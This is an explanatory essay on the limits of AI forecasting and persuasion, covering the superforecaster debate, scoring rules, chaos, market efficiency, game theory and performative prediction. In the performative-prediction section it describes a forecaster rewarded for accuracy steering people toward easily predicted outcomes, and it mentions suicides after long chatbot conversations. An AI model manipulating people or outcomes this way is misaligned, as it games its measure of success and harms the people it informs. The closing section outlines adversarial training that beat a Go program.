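# How far AI can predict and influence markets, wars and public opinion

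## What is claimed for AI prediction and influence, and how it is measured

AI systems now forecast prices and political events, play governments in simulated crises, and hold conversations meant to change what people believe. Nearly all of them use deep learning, in which engineers adjust a very large number of values in a program (a neural network) until its outputs closely match a set of examples. The people who buy these systems and the people who fear them are mostly thinking of a rival who can foresee or shape events a little better than they can.

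Forecasting means assigning a probability to an outcome that nobody can yet observe. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7 percent, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster, someone with a proven record among the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one reads the question. The three forecasts are impressively close, but nobody can check them against the outcome until 2040, so researchers prefer questions that settle within weeks or months.

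A conflict simulation is usually a war game, a structured exercise in which players make decisions for each side. For example, a navy that wants to know how a blockade might unfold can have one language model play the blockading government and another play its opponent. The models exchange moves for ten rounds, and the navy runs the game five hundred times with different openings. This produces a range of possible outcomes, but nobody can score the results as a forecast because the blockade may never happen.

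*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), describes a small test of whether AI can change people's minds. After talking with a language model, participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, and the researchers looked at whether the model had persuaded them to do so.

Banks and funds often use neural networks trained on numerical series. Each row of the training data might describe one company in one month, including its past returns, trading volume and accounts, and the network learns to predict the next month's return from that row. It can use only the information in those columns. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast body of text and can take in a newspaper article or a treaty. To forecast with a language model, developers add a scaffold, which is software that makes the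 model search, split up a question and combine several answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes how a scaffold from the company Cassi AI generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, filters it for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and passes their reasoning to a further model that produces the final number.

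Agents trained in simulated games learn from playing rather than from tables or text. AlphaZero, the best-known example, started with little more than the rules of chess and surpassed every human player by playing against itself. Each game gave it new training data, so the supply was unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades rather than hours, because mistakes on a real road are dangerous. Mistakes in a real war are more dangerous still, and a simulated war is only as realistic as the rules its programmers wrote.

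### The dispute over a human ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a technology of the same order as electricity or the internet. They argue that chess is a misleading guide to what AI can do in most other work, where calculation speed matters far less. In many real tasks, they say, much of the error is irreducible, meaning that no better model could remove it with the information available, and people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

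Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their predictions, so some AI successes would not refute them. A narrow win would not count as meaningful outperformance, a win over the average member of the public would be irrelevant, and persuasion would count only if it required some sacrifice from the listener. They consider even the £20 test insufficient, since people often give to charity anyway. They admit that they do not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience or poor calibration (saying 80 percent about things that happen 60 percent of the time). They also leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because its capabilities are classified, so testing their predictions would not settle any question about war games.

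*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, dismisses both predictions as baseless and "already being falsified". Its evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Language models had passed the median member of the public, trailed superforecasters by about 20 percent, and would match them by mid-2027 if the trend held. That trend suggested the prediction about forecasting would fail, but didn't show that it already had. Progress was then faster than projected, and in July 2026 the Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The two sides expect the same thing up to about parity and disagree about what happens beyond it.

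On persuasion, the reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. People lose nothing by agreeing with a debater, so the experiment doesn't meet the condition about self-interest. The reply also lists suicides that followed weeks of conversation with chatbots. Those cases meet the condition, but they have no comparison group, so nobody can tell what would have happened without the chatbot or with a manipulative person in its place.

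*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very fast AI progress, disputes the ceiling itself. It grants that irreducible error exists and that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but argues that there is no reason to place the limit at the human level. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, one in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, and one in 2020 would have chosen unassisted teams of them. This is a fair warning against inferring a ceiling from the current record, but it doesn't establish how much room for improvement remains.

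In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would either beat superforecasters working without AI assistance or achieve better accuracy on representative questions than a respected platform. Their examples of such platforms were Metaculus, a website that pools its users' estimates, and Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and whose prices can be read as probabilities. This standard is lower than the one in the original essay, because a win by any margin would meet it and AI would not have to beat humans with tools. Ren and Khoja also read the essay as ruling out such a result for at least a decade, though the essay gives no deadline in the passage containing its prediction.

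To count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a result would have to show AI beating teams of trained people with ordinary software by a clear margin, on geopolitical questions, over more than one season. There is also disagreement about which human forecasters AI should be compared with. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* defines superforecasting as a team process that pools forecasts from a diverse group of trained people, and denies that Metaculus's professional forecasters are equivalent. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in this distinction. It has also invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest and reports that none has accepted.

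A plateau would support the two, with AI reaching the level of the best humans and staying there while the underlying models keep improving at other work. Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, calls this a great test case and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. Daniel Reeves, who has studied the accuracy of prediction markets, expects something close to the plateau but denies that it would prove much. His *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, 2026) compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so failing to beat people at it is no sign of weakness elsewhere. He tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful test.

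That test is harder to run. Researchers would have to assign people at random to an AI system, a trained human persuader or no persuader, and then see who makes a real sacrifice. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a large one. Experiments can raise the stakes from £20, but they will probably stop well short of the dangerous acts that make the claim matter.

### Lasting advantage and its four limits

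The people selling AI prediction systems promise large benefits as well as accuracy. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch expects that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking". Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest to buy, and worries that Russia or China may have better systems. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* says that forecasts consistently a few percent better than most people's are worth billions on the stock market.

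All of these claims are about an advantage over rivals. A durable strategic advantage is one that lasts long enough to change outcomes, even after rivals notice, copy or counter it. An accurate system gives no such advantage if everyone has it, and a real advantage can disappear before anyone uses it for something important. Four limits affect how long an advantage lasts.

*Data quality* is the amount, relevance and accuracy of the examples a system learns from and the information it receives. ForecastBench contains questions built from long-running series, such as share prices, and questions about one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that AI has structural advantages on the series, where past data is abundant and feedback is quick. Coups and invasions do not provide abundant data or quick feedback.

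*Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run a system, and the cost of that power. At $8 per forecast, a ministry could easily afford a single forecast, but a fund that wanted new estimates on ten thousand contracts every hour would pay $80,000 an hour.

*Adversarial response* is what rivals do to make a forecast wrong, a model fail or a message useless. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. He said he could not do it again because the system had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AI were starting to compete for the rest. Among states, the problem is that rivals copy each other's capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that adversaries can match the most advanced capabilities within months, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named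 after their essay.

*Verification* means confirming that a system performs as claimed before relying on it. The health-software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool already had the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Hospitals see enough patients to discover such a fault, but an army may get only one trial of a new system for warning of invasion.

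### The yardsticks

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

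Suppose the best possible estimate of an event's chance, given the available information, is q. A forecaster who states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's own mistake. It is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating their honest estimate. The second term is the irreducible error. If q is 0.7, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that good human teams have already pushed the first term close to zero in geopolitics. But nobody observes q, so nobody can tell from a score how much of it is mistake and how much is chance.

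Scores on different sets of questions also can't be compared directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander puts the improvement over constant 50 percent guesses at 0.13 points for Metaculus's professionals, mostly on geopolitics, and at 0.04 for prediction markets on sport, where leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. Differences in this field are small. On the adjusted scale, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.117 and Grok 4.20, tested a year later, scored 0.102.

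An AI system can also score well by repeating market prices. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. A system that repeats the price is as accurate as the market, but it earns nothing by betting against it.

Any of these numbers is informative only if it is out-of-sample, meaning measured on data that were not used to build the model. A backtest applies a method to past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. Look-ahead bias inflates the results if the model has already seen what happened next. Language models are especially prone to this because their training text may include news reports of the outcome. Researchers can restrict a backtest to events after the model's training text ends, as the Financial Times did with American interest-rate decisions, or they can ask about future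 events and wait for the outcomes. Even then, a good record on plain questions may not carry over to the questions decision-makers ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if this party wins, how will the chance of a crash change?"

Studies of influence measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who got a message and a control group. If support for a policy averages 46 on a scale of 0 to 100 among people who talked with a chatbot and 42 among people who did not, the effect is 4 points. If people were assigned to the two groups at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the conversation. The same average could result from everyone moving by 4 points or from one person in ten moving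 by 40. The effect is also based on questionnaire answers, which may not carry over to votes.

War games have no agreed measure of this kind. Researchers can compare a model's moves with those of human players, or check whether small changes in wording change the model's moves, but neither test shows what a real government would do.

Six kinds of evidence help to assess these claims. Theory can set bounds on what any forecaster or first mover could gain, provided the world fits its assumptions. Backtests on stock returns and economic series supply thousands of observations with little effort, but their results are the easiest to inflate. Tournaments on future events rule out look-ahead bias, but they take longer and cover fewer questions. Simulations can cover situations for which no data exist, but the lack of data also makes them hard to check. Randomised experiments isolate the effect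 of a conversation on opinion, though mostly among people who have agreed to take part. Records from markets, wars and campaigns show how systems perform against opponents who respond, but much of the record is secret or comes from people with something to sell.

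## Theory: how much of the future can be forecast at all

The irreducible part of a Brier score, q(1 − q), depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the event. Suppose there is an even chance that a government orders an attack this month. Troops attack 90 percent of the time after an order and 10 percent of the time without one, because a local commander may act alone. For an outsider who knows only these odds, the best forecast is 50 percent, with an expected score of 0.25. A spy who learns whether the order was given will forecast 90 or 10 percent and can expect a score of 0.09, which is almost two thirds less than the outsider's "irreducible" error.

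Statisticians call the randomness that would remain under perfect knowledge aleatoric error, and everything else epistemic error. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, split the epistemic part further, so that the total becomes:

error = poor or missing inputs + poor measurement of the outcome + a poor model + chance

Researchers can reduce every source of error except chance. When a model stops improving, the remaining error may be chance, or it may come from a variable that nobody has thought to record. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know whether a field has reached the limit of what it can predict. They point to research on how people's lives turn out, where models using ordinary social surveys predicted poorly, but newer work with administrative records and even childhood essays is starting to reach high accuracy.

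Because of this objection, Narayanan and Kapoor can't prove from a plateau in scores that good human teams have removed all the reducible error, and critics of their human ceiling can't assume that the remaining error contains anything a machine could use. Yan and Rahal also assume that the process behind the outcomes stays the same over time, which is a safer assumption for life courses than for wars. They accept that chance may play a large part, and that how large depends on the question. For example, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than how they will vote three elections from now.

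### Small errors that grow

The weather is the standard example of why forecasts get worse with distance. Meteorologists know the equations well, but they start from imperfect measurements, and small errors in the starting point grow. Suppose they double every two days. An initial error e then becomes, after t days:

e × 2^(t/2)

If a forecast is useless once its temperatures are wrong by 3.2 degrees, and the error doubles every two days, then an initial error of 0.1 degrees makes it useless after five doublings, or ten days. If the initial measurements were 1,000 times more precise, the error would need about ten more doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and the forecast would last about 20 days longer. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement. A faster computer can't replace these measurements, because the missing information isn't in the data.

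Some people think this limits intelligence in general. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that beyond some point things "become too misty to compute any more", however much processing power one has. Daniel Reeves similarly says in AGI Friday that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather.

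The comparison with weather applies only loosely to societies. Meteorologists can estimate how fast errors grow by running the same model from slightly different starting points. Nobody has a comparable model of a government, so nobody can calculate how quickly errors in forecasting a coup would double. Some small causes have enormous effects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But many small disturbances die out because laws and habits return events to their usual course. For example, a minister's illness rarely changes the date of an election. Unlike the weather, people may also react to a forecast.

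Human forecasting records don't suggest a fixed horizon either. Sotala notes that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants in the same tournament were at 100 days. They hadn't measured the world a thousand times more finely, and at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. The other participants must therefore have been well short of the limit, though the comparison doesn't show how far short the superforecasters were.

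### Predicting what spreads on Twitter

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate prediction errors caused by poor models from those caused by true randomness, in a setting with unusually rich data. They predicted how many times users would retweet a post containing a link, using only information from before the post appeared. Many earlier researchers had made their predictions after seeing a post begin to spread, which is much easier.

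The data covered 852 million posts from February 2015, by about 51 million users, with links to 100 popular English-language sites. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They measured success by the share of the variance in retweets that a model explained:

R² = 1 − (variance left after the prediction) / (total variance)

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. Information about the content, including the earlier success of the same link, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets for the user's recent posts raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of posts with complete information. That average alone did almost as well as all the variables together, and more than half the variance remained unexplained.

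The model could still have been the cause, so Martin and colleagues simulated a Twitter network of 7 million accounts and knew everything about its starting conditions. Each post had a set infectiousness, the average number of further users who would catch it from each person who shared it, and random draws decided who did. The researchers released the same post from the same account 1,000 times, and repeated this for every combination of 10,000 accounts and 800 levels of infectiousness, for a total of 8 billion runs. Only the random draws differed within each set of 1,000 runs, so any variation in the results came from luck.

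When all posts were equally infectious, perfect knowledge of the starting conditions gave an R² of 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15 percent around its average, perfect knowledge gave only 0.60, probably because the more infectious posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes barely spread at all. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R², in one case from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20 to 30 percent.

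Martin and colleagues infer that the realistic limit is close to what they achieved, and probably lower in fields with less data. But the researchers built luck into their simulation by using a random draw to decide whether a simulated user shares a post. Real users share posts because they are bored or angry or know the author, and a model with access to those facts could predict some of what counts as luck in the simulation. The models of the real data also had only a rough description of each post, such as its site and topic, whereas a language model could now read the linked article. The 0.60 is therefore a ceiling for one simplified description of Twitter, as one would expect from Yan and Rahal's objection.

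### Markets against simple formulas

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best humans. However, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system slightly less accurate than market prices on questions harder than ForecastBench's, and *AI forecasting in 2026* still puts Metaculus's professional forecasters ahead of the bots. Reeves expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. His main evidence is a study from well before language models, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010). It compared prediction markets with much simpler methods on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening-weekend takings of 97 films.

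For football, they used this formula:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

Home teams win 58 percent of games. One formula estimates a home team's chance of winning by adding to that figure half the difference between the two teams' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of 16 and the visitors 8 of 16, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70 percent. When the researchers converted such forecasts into winning margins, the formula's typical error was only 3 percent larger than the Las Vegas betting market's error of 13.3 points. A model that used only home advantage had an error of 14.5 points. For films, a play-money market beat a model based on the number of screens and web searches by 6 percent.

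Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams equal, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest athlete always won. He also thinks the percentages understate what the markets achieved. Knowing the teams' records cuts the typical error by 0.8 points on the scoreboard (he calls them percentage points) compared with using home advantage alone. The market cuts it by another 0.4, half as much as the records do.

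Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about sport. They repeated the test on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, where the result should be easier to predict. The error was 13.2 points for Las Vegas and 13.5 for the formula. Nobody designs films to be unpredictable either, but the film model used the number of screens, which is partly a human forecast because cinemas presumably give more screens to films they expect to sell.

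Alexander isn't convinced by the lopsided games, because Metaculus's professionals improve on constant guesses about three times as much as sports markets do. But that gap mostly shows that geopolitical questions are easier. His own example, whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month, takes no expertise to answer. A better test would compare the professionals with a simple formula on the same geopolitical questions.

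The football result is also weak evidence about how accurate forecasts can get. Two methods can be similarly accurate and both fall far short of the limit, especially if they rely on similar public information. Goel and colleagues did test whether adding the teams' identities would improve the betting market's predictions, and it did not, so an easy gain in football is unlikely. In a blog post that shares the study's title, *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel (2010) accepts that markets may have a larger advantage in other fields, or that a small advantage may matter more there.

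### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander then tries to estimate how good the best possible AI forecaster could be. He uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which always guessing 50 percent scores −20, GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He estimates the limit by analogy with three earlier advances, which he calls anchors.

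Under the market anchor, AI would improve on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models. Under the Samotsvety anchor, AI would beat that team by as much as the team beats ordinary professionals. The chess anchor is based on the handicap that a chess program can give a top human and still win, which is now 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he equates with three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore places AI above Samotsvety by three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

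To show what the scores mean, he imagines a prediction market that gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen, and asks what probability each AI would give on average. The last column below, which is not his, gives the typical gap between the AI's probability and the market's if the AI's probabilities are well calibrated.

| Anchor | Score of the best possible AI | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical disagreement with a 50% price |
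|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

The disagreements are much larger than the averages suggest because even an excellent forecaster sometimes moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the market probability is 50 percent on 200 questions, and a well-calibrated AI forecasts 64 percent on half of them and 36 percent on the other half. Then 64 events from the first group happen and 36 from the second. The AI's average forecast for the 100 events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54 percent. In general, a disagreement of d in either direction produces an average of 0.5 + 2d². The expected Brier score improves only from 0.25 to 0.23, but a trader who could buy at the market price would get contracts worth an expected 64 cents for 50 cents. Reeves's "slightly superhuman" forecaster could be roughly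 as good as the one in Alexander's lowest estimate.

The scores themselves are less secure, and the estimated limit for AI depends heavily on Samotsvety's. Its score of 50 comes from its own track record page, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers suggested 40 for messier real-world conditions. If the team scores 40, its lead over the professionals falls from 15 points to 5, and the Samotsvety anchor gives 45 instead of 65, which is below the 50 the team may already score. The chess anchor depends on the same lead. Adding three times the lead to the team's score gives 55 if the team scores 40 and 95 if it scores 50. Alexander's figure is 85, but he doesn't show how he gets it.

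Chess is also a doubtful guide because it involves no chance and no hidden information. Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times. He answers that he uses chess only to see how close top humans come to perfect play, not how easily anyone could build a better player. But every human shortfall in chess is a mistake that a better player could avoid, while in forecasting some of the shortfall is due to chance, and the argument is about how much.

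Alexander acknowledges many of these weaknesses. He guessed some of the reference points, relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic and used a logarithmic scale that could hide the levelling-off he was looking for. He also says that the true gain could be completely different if AI is much better or worse than past technologies. He still puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent. The anchors can't really support that figure, since each assumes that AI will bring an improvement of a familiar size. Reeves limits his claim to the next couple of years and says that it may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

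### Whether humans are near the limit

Like the AI Futures Project, Sotala sees no reason to place the limits of prediction at the human level. Sotala argues that the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals restrict human intelligence but don't affect how predictable the world is, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of prediction matched the limits of human ability. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually handle about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Better tools can also make a field more predictable, as meteorological theory did for the weather.

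But none of this shows how large the gap is. More variables help only if there are enough past cases to learn how they interact. In football and film, two or three variables already captured nearly everything the markets could predict. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is practically impossible for anyone, but Alexander suspects that chance plays very little part in some long-range questions. For example, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a brilliant enough analyst could work out today.

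An AI could also gain an advantage without seeing much further ahead. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker, because outcomes in both are very uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. Sotala argues that expert players win by responding better as the position changes, rather than by planning the whole game from the first move. Similarly, perhaps nobody can forecast a surprise attack like that of 11 September 2001, but once it has happened, a good forecaster can estimate how likely the United States is to threaten the Taliban and how likely the Taliban are to give in.

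## Theory: what happens to an advantage when rivals respond

A trader who pays 50 cents for contracts worth an expected 64 cents can profit only while the price stays too low. Other traders with the same forecast will also buy, which will raise the price. An army that predicts an ambush and changes its route has a similar problem, because the enemy may see the change and move the ambush. In theory, rivals can remove an advantage by gathering the same information, acting at random, reacting to the forecast itself, or searching for situations in which the forecaster's model fails.

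### Competition for information

If prices reflected everything research could uncover, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it. Prices could not then reflect what nobody had found out. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, a 1980 paper by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, describes a market that avoids this contradiction because its prices only partly reveal costly information.

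Traders in their model choose between a safe asset and a risky one, whose return is

return = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ in advance by paying c, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who know θ is high buy more, which raises the price. The other traders see only the price. They know a high price often means good news, but the asset's supply also varies at random, so it may only mean that few units are for sale. Informed traders therefore give away part of their information whenever they trade on it, and the random supply hides the rest.

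As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. Traders go on switching between the two groups until both do equally well after costs. At that point, the price leaves this share of the variation in θ unrevealed:

unrevealed share = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so better information means a higher n. Suppose n is 1 and the cost is low enough that e^(2ac) is 1.1. The unrevealed share is then 10 percent. If the cost halves, it falls to about 5 percent. Cheap AI forecasts should have the same effect. Prices become more accurate, but the traders who buy the forecasts do no better than those who only watch the price. More randomness in the supply doesn't help them either, since it attracts just enough new informed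 traders to return the unrevealed share to its previous level. Grossman and Stiglitz also expect little trading when information costs almost nothing, because nearly everyone then holds the same beliefs.

An example with invented numbers shows how competition reduces firms' profits. Suppose mispriced assets offer a total of $100 million a year, the firms that look for them share it equally, and each spends $10 million a year on data, staff and computers. A single firm makes a profit of $90 million a year. Two firms make $40 million each, five make $10 million each, and ten make nothing. If one of the ten halves its costs with AI, it makes $5 million a year. Once every firm can halve its costs, the market supports twenty firms, which again make no profit, and the whole $100 million goes to the people who sell data, labour and computing.

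The example assumes that competing firms share the money equally and that any firm can enter. A firm that always trades first could take most of the money, and a firm with data that nobody else can buy might never face a competitor. Neither the example nor the 1980 model includes time, so they can't be used to estimate how long the first firm will earn its $90 million. Researchers need trading records to measure how quickly a profitable signal fades.

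### Opponents who act at random

In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the first player is in effect trying to predict the second. If the second player shows heads with probability h and the first guesses heads with probability r, then

chance of a correct guess = r × h + (1 − r) × (1 − h)

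When h is 0.5, this is 0.5 for every value of r. Data about earlier rounds can't help, because a player who mixes evenly makes each choice independently of the last. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that similar protection exists in every two-player game with a finite number of moves where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has some mix of moves that guarantees a certain average result, even against an opponent who knows the mix.

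The best mix is often uneven, which can make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose an attacker can take a northern road or a southern one. The attacker gains 2 if the northern road is unguarded, 1 if the southern road is unguarded, and nothing on a guarded road. The attacker's best mix is to go north one time in three. A defender who always predicts "south" and guards that road is right two thirds of the time but loses 2 in the remaining third, for an average loss of 2/3. A defender who always guards the north loses 1 two thirds of the time, which is the same average loss, so the first defender's more accurate predictions give no advantage.

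Real opponents often fall short of ideal mixing. People who try to act at random tend to switch too often. If someone choosing between two options switches 60 percent of the time, a predictor who always guesses a switch will be right 60 percent of the time. Military doctrine and office routine also produce habits. Some choices take weeks of preparation that satellites can photograph, so the defender can see what the opponent has already chosen instead of having to predict it.

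*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that profits from opponents' habits in Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions of the game. The program reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It won more from weak opponents with that record than without it, even when they were of types it had not met in training. It also recognised strong opponents and adjusted its play. But the weak opponents were simple strategies the researchers wrote by hand, and a human who kept losing would probably change tactics. If someone shows heads 60 percent of the time, a predictor who always guesses heads will win most rounds, but will lose every round once that person switches to tails.

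### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can't predict the effects of a new policy from historical data alone, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, although Ragnar Frisch had made the same argument in 1938. It also applies to defence. Suppose a country's neighbour has held forty large military exercises near the border without invading, and the country put its troops on alert each time. A model trained on this record would predict that the next exercise will be harmless, but the record only shows what the neighbour does when it faces prepared defenders. If the government skips the next alert because of the model's forecast, it removes the condition that made the forecast accurate.

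*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers usually notice only that their model has become less accurate, and retrain it on newer data. The retrained model then changes people's behaviour again. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that appear after people act on its predictions, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

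For example, suppose a government publishes a warning p, its estimate of the chance that a neighbour will attack, and a higher warning leads to more defensive preparation:

chance of attack = 0.8 − 0.6p

Without a warning, the chance is 80 percent. If the government publishes that figure, the preparations reduce the chance to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 32 percent, and the forecast is badly wrong. If it publishes 32 percent instead, people prepare less and the chance rises to 61 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent, the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.6p, is still correct after publication.

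An analyst could find this number by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the latest observed rate. The forecasts would run 80, 32, 61, 44 and 54 percent, with each error 0.6 times as large as the one before. If small changes in the warning had a much stronger effect near 50 percent, the forecasts would swing further away each time. Perdomo and colleagues give general conditions under which repeated retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to any method of continual updating whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model.

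Sometimes no forecast can remain accurate once people react to it. Suppose the government reinforces the border only if the forecast chance of attack exceeds 50 percent, and reinforcement cuts the actual chance from 80 to 20 percent. Any forecast of 50 percent or less is then too low, because the actual chance stays at 80 percent, and any forecast above 50 percent is too high, because the actual chance falls to 20 percent.

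Even a stable forecast can score poorly. In the first example, the published 50 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as always guessing 50 percent, and no other published number would score better. Yet the warning reduces the chance of attack by 30 percentage points. A warning of 100 percent would reduce it to 20 percent, but its expected score would be 0.8, which is much worse, and people would stop preparing after a few false alarms. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a forecaster finds patterns in how people already behave, from steering, in which the forecast changes their behaviour. Doctors steer deliberately. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, they often predict an illness in order to prevent it. A forecaster paid for accuracy instead has an incentive to steer people towards whatever outcome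 is easiest to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs forecasts that influence events and still match the outcomes so closely that practical tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. It then raises the question of whether such forecasts are valuable.

A secret forecast avoids this problem because people can't react to a number they haven't seen. If the government keeps its estimate secret and does nothing, the chance of attack stays at 80 percent and the estimate is correct, but it is useless until somebody acts on it. If the government moves troops to the border, the neighbour may see them and conclude that its plan is known, just as traders infer good news from a rising price. The government can reveal less by preparing out of sight, for example by stocking hospitals. It can also move the troops during an annual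 exercise, which hides the reason for the movement as random supply hides information in a market. Armies also use deception for this purpose.

### Searching for a model's weak points

A rival can also look for inputs that make a model fail. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such attacks as another case of performative prediction, since the attacker changes the input to change the model's output. Some of the clearest experiments come from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them.

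*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the values inside it. The second program started with a random network and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

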